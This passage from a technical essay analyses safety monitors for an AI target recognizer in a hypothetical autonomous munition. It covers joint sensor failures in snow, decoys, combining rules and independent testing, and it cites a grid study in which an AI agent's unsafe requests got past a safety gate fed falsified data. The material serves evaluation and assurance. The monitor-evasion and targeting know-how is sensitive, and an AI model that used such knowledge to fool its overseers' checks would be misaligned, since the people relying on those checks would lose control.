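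In snow the thermal monitor misses 90% of errors. If the radar monitor's misses are independent of these, 18% of errors get past both monitors. Wet snow is worse, because liquid water absorbs and reflects radio waves far more than dry snow does. Suppose that 60% of errors get past both monitors in wet snow. These figures are also invented, and the table assumes that all of the year's snow is of one kind.

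| Monitors | Both (or the only one) miss in snow | False engagements | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thermal only** | 90% | 1 in 138 | 27% |
| **Radar only, dry snow** | 20% | 1 in 500 | 80% |
| **Thermal and radar, dry snow** | 18% | 1 in 690 | 85% |
| **Thermal and radar, wet snow** | 60% | 1 in 210 | 52% |

The radar provides most of the benefit. In dry snow, adding the thermal monitor to the radar improves the rate only from one in 500 to one in 690. Much of that gain comes from ordinary encounters, in which the thermal monitor misses just 3% of errors.

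The benefit also depends on having snow in the radar monitor's training data. If that monitor were trained only on dry-season data, it would have the same gap as the first.

### Rules for combining two monitors

Letting either monitor block has a price. If each wrongly blocks 4% of valid engagements, and these errors are independent, the share that at least one of them blocks is

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%$$

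or nearly twice as many false inhibitions. The total could be as low as 4%, if both block the same engagements, or as high as 8%, if they never do. So a designer wants the monitors to overlap in their false inhibitions but not in their misses.

Requiring both monitors to block would cut false inhibitions to 0.16%. But an attack would then go ahead if either monitor missed the error, which happens 92% of the time in dry snow. The munition would make one false engagement in about 128 encounters, slightly worse than with the thermal monitor alone.

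Averaging the monitors' scores can cancel a correct warning. Suppose each monitor rates an object from 0 (ordinary) to 10 (very suspicious), and the weapon blocks the attack if the average is 5 or higher. The thermal monitor wrongly gives the timber truck a 1, and the radar monitor correctly gives it an 8. The average is 4.5, so the attack goes ahead. Averaging works better when both scores are noisy measurements of the same thing, but in snow one of them is consistently wrong in the same direction.

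Designers also have to decide what a monitor does when its sensor shows very little. One option is to block an attack only if the radar shows something unlike a launcher, but heavy rain may hide the mismatch, and the monitor then permits the attack. The second option is to permit an attack only if the radar shows a positive match with a launcher, so that the monitor blocks when the echo is blank or blurred. The 60% figure for wet snow assumes something closer to the first option. With the second, the munition would attack fewer timber trucks, but it might also attack hardly any launchers until the weather cleared. The second option is the better default for a weapon meant to search on its own, because the lack of a warning from a blinded sensor is no evidence about the truck.

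### Weather that degrades several sensors

Driving data suggest that bad weather can degrade more than one sensor at once. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 recordings in K-Radar, a collection of camera, lidar and radar data, by how much of the camera image was usable. The weather left the image clear in 21 recordings, hid part of it in 28, and hid all of it in nine. The paper warns that lidar and radar may be degraded in those nine as well. The nine recordings make up 16% of the collection, though this is not an estimate of how common such weather is. A designer would want to count joint failures in these recordings in particular.

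Average precision, the usual score in this field, cannot supply that count because it measures the combined output of all the sensors. A system can score well because the radar often compensates for the camera, and still fail badly whenever both are degraded. *RAF* also evaluates only saloon cars on K-Radar, so its results are weak evidence about whether a system can tell one kind of truck from another.

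Simulated tests can overstate the benefit of adding radar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) simulated bad weather for cameras and lidar but left the radar data unchanged, because there was no validated model of how weather degrades radar. This was reasonable for cars, since the paper cites real recordings in which radar detection stayed stable in fog and rain. But because the simulated weather never affects the radar, the test can't show when radar and a camera would fail together.

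Detection can also improve in weather labeled as worse. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that lidar detection of vehicles in two winter datasets got better as snowfall became heavier. Falling snow added noise, but vehicles in heavier snow also returned more laser points, which outweighed the noise. They suspect that settled snow enlarges a vehicle's surface and makes shiny paint scatter more light back to the sensor, but they have not yet confirmed this.

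For the munition, "snow" is therefore too broad a category. If three quarters of the snowy test encounters were in dry snow, both monitors would miss the same 28.5% of errors, giving one false engagement in about 440 encounters. The actual rate would be lower in a dry winter and much higher in a wet one. Testers should record how wet the snow is, how much of it lies on the vehicle and how strong the radar's echoes are, then count joint misses separately for each set of conditions.

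### Faults and assumptions that sensors share

Sensors that work on different physical principles can still fail together because of how engineers mount, time, train or combine them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that methods for combining sensors often assume that their faults are independent. This assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera but does not affect the radar. It can fail when data arrive late or the sensors point in slightly different directions, because each sensor still appears to work normally.

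If a mounting bracket bends by one degree, the radar will point 17 metres to one side of where the thermal camera is pointing at a distance of one kilometre. If a real launcher is parked that far from the timber truck, the radar measures the launcher's steel tubes while the camera measures the truck, and the radar's monitor permits the attack on the truck.

Late data have a similar effect. The fault-simulation software delays camera and lidar frames by up to 0.8 seconds and radar frames by up to two seconds. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 28 metres in two seconds. Engineers could apply these faults to the munition's recorded data. But the software processes each sensor's data separately and applies at most one fault to a frame, so to test a shared fault, they would have to schedule matching faults in both recordings.

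A navigation error can affect both sensors at once. If the munition calculates its position wrongly, both search the wrong area. They may find a vehicle there and agree on what it is, and a geofence that uses the same position would permit the attack. Comparing the radar and thermal images would not reveal the error, but an independent position estimate, such as one based on recognizable features of the landscape, might.

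A labelling error for one sensor can spread to the other. Radar data are hard for people to interpret, so it is easier to label a vehicle in the thermal image and copy the label to the radar data recorded at the same moment. If someone mislabels a crane as a launcher in the thermal image, the radar monitor is then trained on the same error, unless the radar labels come from a separate record of the vehicles.

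Military forces also build decoys that imitate a vehicle in more than one band, such as its heat and its radar echo. Two sensors can measure such a decoy correctly and still misidentify it as a vehicle. Because an opponent may try to deceive several sensors at once, tests in natural weather can't establish how often the sensors will fail together in war.

The last problem arises when a designer merges the sensors' data before the monitor receives them. A recognizer may well perform better on a merged radar and thermal image, but if the monitor receives only that image, the two components again share one input, including any errors from the merging. The merging software may also have given less weight to the radar data that would have contradicted the label. The munition's radar monitor should receive the radar data directly, even if the recognizer uses them too.

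### Munitions with more than one kind of sensor

For decades, armed forces have used several sensors together to select targets, mostly with programmed target profiles instead of trained networks. Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, describes artillery shells that each release two small munitions over an area. Each munition scans the ground as it descends and fires a metal slug at a vehicle that matches a stored profile. If it finds no match, it destroys itself.

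The German SMArt 155 uses infrared sensors, a radar and a radiometer, which detects natural radiation at radar-like wavelengths. The radiometer helps identify material because bare metal reflects the cold sky and registers as cold even when the engine is hot. Steel tubes and dry logs would give quite different readings from above, but a layer of wet snow over both could hide the difference.

The Franco-Swedish BONUS Mk II has the clearest veto. An object's infrared signal must fit the target profile, and a laser must also find that the object has the right shape. The munition rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. Requiring both matches should prevent attacks on many hot objects that are not vehicles, such as fires. It would probably do less to protect the timber truck, which is about the same height and width as a truck-mounted launcher.

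Having several sensors did not make the earlier weapons dependable. The American SADARM had two infrared bands, radar and a radiometer, much like SMArt. Jenzen-Jones reports that early versions suffered more from bad weather and cluttered backgrounds, and that the US Army stopped buying the shell in fiscal year 2000, largely because of its reliability and cost. In Iraq in 2003, the army fired 108 shells carrying 216 submunitions and counted 48 destroyed vehicles. That count does not show how many submunitions rejected or accepted a wrong vehicle. Older weapons of this kind still in service have a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

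Advertising for the weapons is more confident. *SMArt 155* (2017), a brochure from General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, the company's American sales partner, promises predictable effects "in all weather and environments". It gives no error rates by weather, which a buyer would need to check the claim.

The British missile Brimstone has two sensors for a different reason. CSIS recounts that the first version, in service from 2005, had only a radar, and could search a set area for vehicles by itself. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a laser seeker. This seeker does not identify anything. It homes in on the spot where someone is pointing a laser, so it adds a person's choice of target. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), from the missile's manufacturer, lists three modes:

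- laser guidance alone, for stationary targets that the radar can hardly detect
- laser and radar together, for fast targets in cluttered surroundings
- fire-and-forget, in which the missile attacks without further guidance from the crew

In the first mode, the radar does not check the laser. In a 2013 test of the newer Brimstone 2, the missile found its target by laser and then switched to radar for the final approach. Using the sensors in turn helps a missile hit a moving vehicle, but it does not let either sensor block the attack. CSIS reports a hit rate above 98% in Libya in 2011, but a hit rate measures only whether the missile hit what it was aiming at, so a munition that struck a timber truck it had mistaken for a target would count as a hit.

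The American StormBreaker glide bomb, also known as the Small Diameter Bomb II, carries three kinds of sensor. Southern Maryland News Net's *Navy Declares Initial Operational Capability for SDB II on Super Hornet* (2026) reports that the US Navy recently declared it operational on one of its fighters. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says the bomb uses radar and infrared in its normal mode and correctly told wheeled vehicles from tracked ones in early tests. That distinction could protect a timber truck from a bomb searching for tanks, but not from one searching for a launcher, which is also wheeled. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)* adds that a satellite-aided navigation unit guides the bomb to the place where it starts searching, which makes navigation a possible common cause of error for all its sensors.

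Neither Jenzen-Jones nor CSIS reports how often the second sensor rejected a wrong vehicle that the first had accepted, which is the figure that would show how much a second sensor protects people. The weapons are evidence that engineers can fit two kinds of sensor into a small munition, but not of what share of the first sensor's mistakes the second would catch.

### Gathering fresh evidence

A munition that circles can also look again from another angle before it attacks. Logs and launch tubes may be hard to tell apart from the side, but the logs' cut ends are visible from behind. Radar echoes also change with the angle, because a flat metal surface reflects most strongly when it faces the radar.

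A second look by the same thermal monitor may add very little. Even if its two looks were independent, it would miss an error both times in 81% of snow cases, compared with 90% for a single look. The looks are not independent, because the network hasn't learned what the end of a log looks like, and a better view doesn't change that. The new angle is more useful to the radar monitor or to an operator. A disagreement between the two kinds of sensor can also prompt the weapon to ask the operator, which it would never do if the recognizer were confident and a thermal monitor alone flagged nothing.

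The best measurements of how much fresh evidence helps come from studies of electricity grids. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a local grid in which an AI agent asks to let solar panels export more power. A safety gate calculates the resulting voltages and refuses the request if any would be too high. The agent and the gate both rely on data from the solar panels, and when an attacker falsified these data, the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

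Xia's alternative gate also reads up to four electricity meters that the attacker doesn't control, near the places where the request would raise the voltage most. It approves only if, at each meter,

$$y + \Delta v \le V_{\max}$$

where $y$ is the meter's reading, $\Delta v$ the predicted rise and $V_{\max}$ the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.05 times the normal voltage and the predicted rise is 0.015. If the falsified data put the present voltage at 1.03, the first gate expects 1.045 and approves. A meter reads the true value, 1.04, so the second gate expects 1.055 and refuses.

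The second gate, which could also try out part of a request and observe the effect, approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests. It also rejected 22% of the safe ones, though Xia had deliberately chosen safe requests within 1% of the limit. Other ways of checking did much worse:

| Check | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|
| **Same data as the agent** | 95% |
| **Ask the solar panels again** | 94% |
| **Check that the meters roughly agree with the estimate** | 58% |
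| **Add each meter's reading to the predicted rise** | 3.2% |

A second query has the same blind spot as the first. The third row shows that a radar image and a thermal image may agree, within the radar's accuracy, even though the label is wrong. The radar monitor should therefore check whether the object is a launcher, not merely whether the radar data fit the thermal image.

The grid study also measured how much merging evidence too early weakened the check. When Xia fed the four readings into the overall voltage estimate, they corrected only about a sixth of the false shift, because the falsified data outweighed them. With both gates set to reject about 10% of safe requests, the merged version approved 32% of unsafe ones, while the direct check approved 8%. Giving all the solar data much less weight nearly closed the gap, but this required knowing in advance which data to distrust. Merging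 did better when the attacker had falsified only a small part of the data.

The choice of meters also mattered. When the gate selected them using the falsified estimate, it approved 15% of the unsafe requests instead of 3.2%. A munition should therefore not use the recognizer's output to set the angle for a second look, for instance by going wherever the launcher score is highest. A fixed rule, such as a quarter turn around the vehicle, avoids relying on that output.

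Wrong records were harder to overcome than false data. Some of Xia's tests listed a solar unit on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, so the meters were mislabeled too. Reading the meters then reduced unsafe approvals only from 42% to 28%. Also carrying out part of the request as a trial reduced them to 12%. Copied labels would affect a radar monitor in a similar way, but a munition cannot carry out part of an attack to see what happens.

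The percentages do not apply to weapons, because a meter can measure voltage directly against a fixed limit, but no instrument measures whether a truck is a military target. The comparison between the checks still applies, since it concerns where evidence comes from and how a gate uses it.

More looks also mean more chances to block a valid attack. Xia's gate rejected 11% of safe requests with one meter and 37% with sixteen. A second look also takes the munition time. Flying a quarter of a circle with a radius of 300 metres at 50 metres per second takes about nine seconds, and a truck on the road travels 130 metres in that time. The weapon has to keep track of the truck, or the second look may be at a different vehicle.

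Repeated looks become dangerous if any one of them can give permission. Suppose the radar monitor misses an error on 20% of looks, independently each time, and the munition keeps circling after a block. The chance that the monitor permits the attack at least once in $n$ looks is

$$1 - 0.8^n$$

which is 67% after five looks and 89% after ten. A weapon designed to be patient would gradually wear down its own monitor. To prevent this, the control logic should remember a block for as long as it can follow the vehicle, and let only an operator with new information lift it.

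## Testing the monitor independently

The miss rates given for the munition's monitors are invented. For a real weapon, someone has to measure these rates, and the developers are poorly suited to do so because they tend to test in conditions they already thought of. The munition's developers, for example, tested the recognizer and the monitor on more dry-season images, and both did well.

A larger test on dry-season images would only have increased confidence in the wrong figure. In ordinary encounters the recognizer errs 0.2% of the time and the monitor misses 3% of those errors, so a test without snow would find about one false engagement in 17,000 encounters, while the true rate is one in 138.

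### Who owns the test data

The most relevant American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Where it comes from | Developers see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Real or synthetic data | Yes | Train the model |
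| **Validation** | Same population as the training data | Yes | Tune the model's settings |
| **Test** | Possibly the same population again | Yes | Assess the finished model |
| **Independent test** | Pre-existing scenarios, such as those used in defense planning | No | Assess operational performance |

An independent test set shares no instances with the other three, and the testers withhold it from the developers. It has to represent real operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include out-of-distribution (OOD) samples alongside ones that resemble the training data.

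A buyer should watch for the case in the third row, because a supplier can truthfully report excellent results on "test data" that its own engineers have seen and that came from the same recordings as the training images.

The operational testers and a "trusted agent" appointed by the programme manager reserve the independent data. The testers also get access to the training images and the model's specifications, which they need to check for overlap between the training data and the independent data.

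Withheld data also become less useful with repeated use, because the developers learn a little about what the set contains each time the testers report a score. If the testers hand back the images that caused failures, those images become development data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends keeping such sets secret and rotating them. The article is about AI systems that write and check software, but the reasoning applies directly here.

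Under the Department of Defense manual, test plans will consider each model in a system and the models' combined outcomes. An obvious way to assess the combined outcomes would be to count the cases in which the recognizer errs and the monitor misses the error, though the manual doesn't prescribe this. The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI, so it might not cover a monitor built on a generative model.

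### New images from an old source

The "no common instance" condition still allows closely related images. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart count as different instances, and so do two images of different trucks in the same field.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much a shared source of training and test images can inflate a score. MSTAR, the standard public set of radar images of military vehicles, has ten types. A modern network trained on it identified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every training and test image, vehicle included, and trained the network again. It still identified 73.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images share enough background for the network to identify a vehicle type from the ground around it. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality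 of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) likewise found that a network can overfit to MSTAR's background and lose little accuracy on the standard test.

Shaya repeated the experiment with ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. A network trained on two of the scenes scored 96.8% on held-out images from those two and 22.8% on the other three. When it was trained and tested on the vehicle alone, it scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background had lowered its accuracy there. The new scenes were also more cluttered, which probably accounts for part of the drop between the old scenes and the new.

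These experiments tested recognizers without monitors, but a monitor fitted to the same images could learn the same background and treat anything parked on dry soil as familiar. Testers can check for this by erasing the truck from a frame and filling the gap with nearby ground. If the recognizer still outputs "launcher" and the monitor still permits the attack, neither depends on the truck.

Old data can also enter a new test as altered copies. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) set the sensible rule that benchmark data must not be used to build either component. But they made their altered images by adding effects such as snow and fog to the datasets they had used to build both, and a training photograph with simulated snow still shows the same scene.

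Testers should therefore separate the data by whole recordings and, as far as they can, by individual vehicle, place and season. Shaya chose not to split images at random because two views of one vehicle from nearly the same direction are almost duplicates.

### Choosing the conditions

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that results from particular tests are hard to generalize. The choice of test conditions therefore matters a great deal.

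The common-cause checklist supplies the first test conditions, since each shared item on it comes with a condition in which it would cause trouble. Combinations of conditions come next. If the testers list six vehicle types, three kinds of ground cover, three distances and three times of day, there are 162 combinations, but 18 well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values, such as "timber truck" with "snow". *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a coverage measure of this kind to find combinations missing from a test set. However, if the testers leave ground cover off the list, the measure can show full coverage even when the test set has no snowy scenes.

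Sahu and Carlan also search for failures deliberately, adding new images to a test set and treating a fall in measured performance as a sign that the additions are good. This is the right approach for finding blind spots, but it makes the average error rate in the test misleading. If testers found the snow problem and added winter scenes until half the encounters were in snow, the munition's false-engagement rate in the test would be 18%, about 25 times the true yearly rate.

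They can have both if they keep separate counts for each condition and then weight them by expected use:

$$P(\text{false engagement}) = \sum_c w_c\, e_c\, m_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of encounters expected in condition $c$, $e_c$ is the recognizer's error rate there, and $m_c$ is the share of those errors that the monitor misses. The testers can then collect as many snow encounters as they like without distorting the total.

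The weights are a forecast of wartime conditions and may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody then knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Reweighting avoids this problem only if the listed conditions capture whatever differs between the two environments.

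### Collecting the recognizer's own errors

The testers now run the recognizer on every non-target in the set and keep the ones it labels as targets. They use only these to estimate the monitor's coverage.

To know which labels are wrong, the testers need an independent source for the correct ones, ideally a record of which vehicle was in front of the camera. If people have to judge the images by eye, they should write down their answers before they see the recognizer's. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads a machine's answer first is no longer independent of it.

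Good recognizers make few errors, but creating more by forcing the label "launcher" onto random non-targets measures only the monitor's average miss rate. For the munition, this method would give a coverage of 95% instead of the real 27%, because nearly all the forced errors are buses and tankers in the dry season, which the recognizer would seldom have mislabelled and which the monitor handles well.

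Other substitutes have similar problems. Errors from an older recognizer, or from another company's, show only where that recognizer was weak. Blurred images test only whether the monitor notices blur. Seeded errors can also be unfairly hard, for instance when a pattern is designed to fool the monitor, and poor coverage of those errors reveals little about how well it catches natural mistakes. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, stress that a monitor's results hold only for the model and domain tested.

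Seeded errors are still useful as a baseline. The coincident-failure ratio compares the monitor's average miss rate, measured on seeded errors, with its miss rate on the recognizer's own errors. Ghanem proposes estimating the ratio this way but does not test the method.

Each encounter should count once. If the camera films a timber truck for ten seconds at ten frames per second and the recognizer mislabels every frame, the 100 wrong labels count as one error. Even separate encounters with the same truck on the same road add little evidence, because whatever caused both components to fail the first time will probably do so again.

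### How many errors a test needs

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the formula for this calculation. If a component fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the testers want 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of the recognizer's errors. They need enough errors that a monitor with a 5% miss rate would have had at most a 5% chance of catching them all:

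$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

So the monitor has to catch 59 errors out of 59.

The number of encounters this takes depends on how often the recognizer errs. At its average error rate of 1%, the testers need about 5,900. In snow, where it errs 40% of the time, they need about 150. In ordinary conditions they need about 29,500. A mixed test of 5,900 encounters would yield roughly 47 errors in snow and 12 in ordinary conditions, too few to support the claim for either condition on its own.

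A monitor that meets the requirement can also fail the test. For example, one with a true miss rate of 3% has only a 17% chance of catching 59 errors in a row. Testers can account for this by collecting more errors and allowing a miss or two.

| Misses allowed | Errors needed | Encounters in snow | Ordinary encounters | Chance that a monitor with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 59 | 150 | 29,500 | 55% |
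| **1** | 93 | 230 | 46,500 | 76% |
| **2** | 124 | 310 | 62,000 | 87% |

They have to choose a row before the test starts. A monitor with a 5% miss rate passes the first test one time in 20, but if its developers can take it ten times, with fresh data each time, the monitor has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

Showing that a monitor is bad takes far less work. A dozen encounters in snow would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one false engagement by the munition. In an afternoon of testing on a snowy road, the developers could have learned more than from tens of thousands of dry-season encounters.

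Where the recognizer rarely errs, testing it together with the monitor may make more sense. About 3,000 ordinary encounters without a false engagement would support, with 95% confidence, a false engagement rate below one in 1,000 for the pair. This test doesn't show how much the monitor contributed, but that matters less when the recognizer rarely errs.

### What to report

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures. Each compares scores for safety ($R^S$) or for progress with the mission ($R^M$), averaged over $n$ test cases:

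$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left(R^S_{\text{with monitor}} - R^S_{\text{without}}\right)$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left(R^S_{\text{perfect recognizer}} - R^S_{\text{with monitor}}\right)$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left(R^M_{\text{without}} - R^M_{\text{with monitor}}\right)$$

For the munition, a simple safety score is 0 for a false engagement and 1 for anything else. The safety gain is then the share of non-target encounters in which the monitor prevents a false engagement, and the residual hazard is the share in which one still happens. They add up to the recognizer's error rate. Measuring the availability cost requires encounters with real launchers. If the recognizer labels them all correctly and the monitor blocks 4% of the engagements, the cost is 0.04.

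| Condition | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.19% | 0.006% |
| **Snow** | 4% | 36% |
| **All** | 0.27% | 0.73% |

The monitor performs worst in snow, where it is nearly useless, yet the safety gain there is about 20 times larger because there are so many more errors to catch. A supplier who advertised only the gain could make snow look like the monitor's best condition.

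The measures can also expose a monitor that does nothing useful. In one experiment, Guerin and colleagues used an image classifier's own features to monitor it on photographs with altered brightness. The safety gain was 0.074, the residual hazard 0.251 and the availability cost 0.154. These figures mean that the monitor rejected 23% of the classifier's wrong answers and 23% of its right ones, so blocking answers at random would have worked as well.

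The verdict on a monitor also depends on what counts as a failure. The same researchers simulated a car whose monitor stops it when the image has too little contrast or when detected objects appear implausibly. Scored frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the pedestrian detector's errors at an availability cost of 0.065. The researchers then scored whole journeys. Accidents had occurred in 15% of the 53 runs, and the monitor prevented half of them, but it cut driving time by 80% because a single alarm ended the run. A weapon's testers should likewise score encounters by whether the munition would have attacked.

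Averages over conditions can hide large differences in a monitor's performance. One monitor in the 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues scored 0.81 at detecting traffic-sign images with heavy simulated snow but −0.28 for heavy fog, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. On everyday photographs, the same method scored −0.01 for snow and 0.47 for fog. Nobody could have predicted its performance in one condition from the other, or on one set of images from the other.

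Ghanem therefore wants the coincident-failure ratio reported separately for each class of fault, with confidence intervals. For a recognizer and monitor, the classes are the conditions. If the monitor misses a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ real errors and a share $p_2$ of $n_2$ forced ones from different encounters, a standard approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}\,\exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-p_1}{n_1 p_1}+\frac{1-p_2}{n_2 p_2}}\right)$$

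Here is a possible result for the munition, from 10,000 encounters in the yearly mix of weather and another 1,000 with forced labels.

| Condition | Real errors missed | Forced errors missed | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 1 of 20 | 29 of 980 | 1.7 | 0.2 to 12 |
| **Snow** | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| **All** | 73 of 100 | 47 of 1,000 | 15.5 | 11 to 21 |

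The first row is nearly useless because its ratio is based on a single miss and could be anything from well below 1 to about 12. If there were no misses, the formula would fail and the testers would need an exact method.

The monitor misses 90% of both kinds of error in snow, so the ratio of 1.0 there is not reassuring. The ratio still helps testers decide whether they have divided up the conditions finely enough. The overall ratio of 15.5 means that something makes the two components fail together, and snow explains most of it, since the ratio drops to about 1 within snow. If the ratio had still been 3 within snow, the testers should have kept looking, perhaps at vehicle types or at wet and dry snow separately.

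### Withholding a whole condition

All of this tests conditions that somebody has listed, and the monitor is there partly for conditions that nobody has. Testers can imitate such a surprise by hiding a known condition from both components:

1. Remove every night image, say, from the recognizer's training data, from the data used to fit the monitor and from the data used to set the thresholds.
2. Rebuild both components without them.
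3. Run the new pair at night and count the recognizer's errors and the monitor's misses.
4. Put the night images back and repeat with rain, then with each of the other conditions.

If coverage stays high for every hidden condition, there is some reason to hope it would also be high for snow. If it ranges from 20% to 95%, nobody should promise a level of coverage for the next unexpected condition. Either way, the result describes recognizer-monitor pairs built by the same method as the pair that goes into the weapon. That final pair was built with data from all the known conditions, so testing it on an unfamiliar one requires data that only the testers hold.

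Rebuilding the thresholds also matters. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) examined this with 24 monitors and nine threats, such as new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. They set each monitor's threshold using familiar images alone, then with the addition of the threat about to be tested, the other eight threats, or all nine. Comparing the results shows how much a monitor's performance depends on knowing the threat in advance. They note that some earlier studies tuned monitors on part of the data used to evaluate them, which assumes away the problem a monitor is supposed to solve.

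They first chose thresholds by the F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of errors blocked with the share of blocks that were justified. In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting monitor rejected every image. Blocking everything scores 0.89 out of 1 if 80% of the images used for tuning are errors. A team that tunes a weapon's monitor on a collection of hard cases could make the same mistake, and would notice only if it also counted false inhibitions.

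Testers should withhold single combinations from training, such as timber trucks in snow, as well as whole conditions, such as snow. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken from some angles above the horizon and tested them at others. With training and test angles 45 degrees apart, accuracy was 22.4% when no vehicle type had training images at the test angle. When most types had them and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, and the network labeled most of their images as types that did have training images at that angle. By analogy, adding winter images of launchers but not of timber trucks might make the recognizer more likely to call a timber truck in snow a launcher. The experiment used radar images of civilian vehicles, so the result may not carry over to this recognizer, but it is a reason to run the test.

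The same study suggests withholding conditions gradually. Accuracy averaged 57% at a gap of 15 degrees, 39% at 30 and 26% at 45. Testing a monitor at increasing distances from the validated conditions would show whether it starts blocking before the recognizer becomes unreliable or only afterwards.

### Injecting conditions and hiring attackers

Condition injection means adding a condition on purpose, in software or in front of the real camera. This lets testers attribute any difference in the results to what they changed. For example, they can film the same truck with its engine cold and then hot, or run the same recording with and without a simulated fault.

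The weakness of injecting conditions into test images is that the injected version may lack the feature that causes the error. Software can draw white flakes over a photograph that a person would recognize as snow, but in the munition's thermal camera, the error comes from cold ground that makes warm logs stand out. A test could include thousands of images with simulated flakes and be counted as covering winter without ever producing the error. Injected conditions therefore need the same comparison with real scenes as simulated training images do.

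An outside red team, free to choose its own methods, would look for something that is not a launcher but that the recognizer labels "launcher" and the monitor lets through. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires live-fire testing to include deliberate attacks on the AI, including evasion (deceiving the system into a wrong result) and data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test it). The independent test set might not contain any such attacks.

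A red team can show that shared blind spots exist, for example by finding 30 objects that defeat both components, but not how often the munition would meet them. Failing to find any is weak evidence that there are none, and its strength depends on how hard the team looked and how different its methods were. Sahu and Carlan suggest treating the errors that still get past the monitor as a measure of the remaining risk and as material for the next test set.

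### What testing cannot show

An outside test team may be less independent than its contract implies. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Testers can meet all three conditions and still use the same foundation model as the developers. If they use it to suggest difficult scenes or label images, their test may omit whatever the developers omitted.

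People share assumptions as well. The independent test set is supposed to draw on pre-existing scenarios and represent real operations, but if the planners expect a summer campaign, a test set that matches their expectations will contain no snow. The manual partly addresses this by suggesting that testers measure how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment, but both measurements still depend on someone's description of that environment.

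Testing is also limited by the number of encounters it requires. To show with 95% confidence that the false-engagement rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million representative encounters with no false engagements. At one new vehicle per minute, day and night, that would take nearly six years.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the problem from the user's side. If someone starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and then sees it work without failure for a period $t_0$, the chance that it will also survive a further period $t$ is

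$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a test with no false engagements, the odds of another equally long run without one are only even. Suppose the munition completed 30,000 test encounters without a false engagement, and an army then bought 1,000 of these munitions and each examined 90 non-targets. The chance of no false engagement in those 90,000 encounters would be 25%.

A team's good record on earlier projects is only limited evidence that its next monitor will work. By Laplace's rule of succession, a team whose method has succeeded in all $n$ of its earlier projects has a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding again. After five good monitors, the sixth has about an 86% chance of being good.

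Testing the recognizer and the monitor separately and multiplying the results would need far fewer encounters. Butler and Finelli explain that nobody can justify this shortcut at very low failure rates, because an experiment can refute the independence it assumes but never establish it. In their example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times more often than if they failed independently. A century of testing would still have a 92% chance of recording no joint failure, and the testers would be tempted to conclude that the versions were independent.

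People who write safety standards know this difficulty well. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

A recognizer and monitor that make one false engagement in 138 encounters fail often enough for tests to measure the rate, so the number of encounters required is no excuse for not testing them. That number does limit what the weapon's supplier can claim afterwards. A few thousand well-chosen encounters in a condition can support a rate of around one in 1,000 for that condition. If the buyer needs one in a million, the additional assurance has to come from something other than test statistics, such as a fixed limit on where and when the weapon may attack.

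## Keeping the evidence valid after an update

A test measures one version of the recognizer with one version of the monitor. The munition's developers would probably retrain the recognizer as soon as they had some winter images. They might leave the monitor unchanged and keep quoting the coverage that the testers measured, but that figure could be wrong for the retrained recognizer.

### Why coverage belongs to the pair

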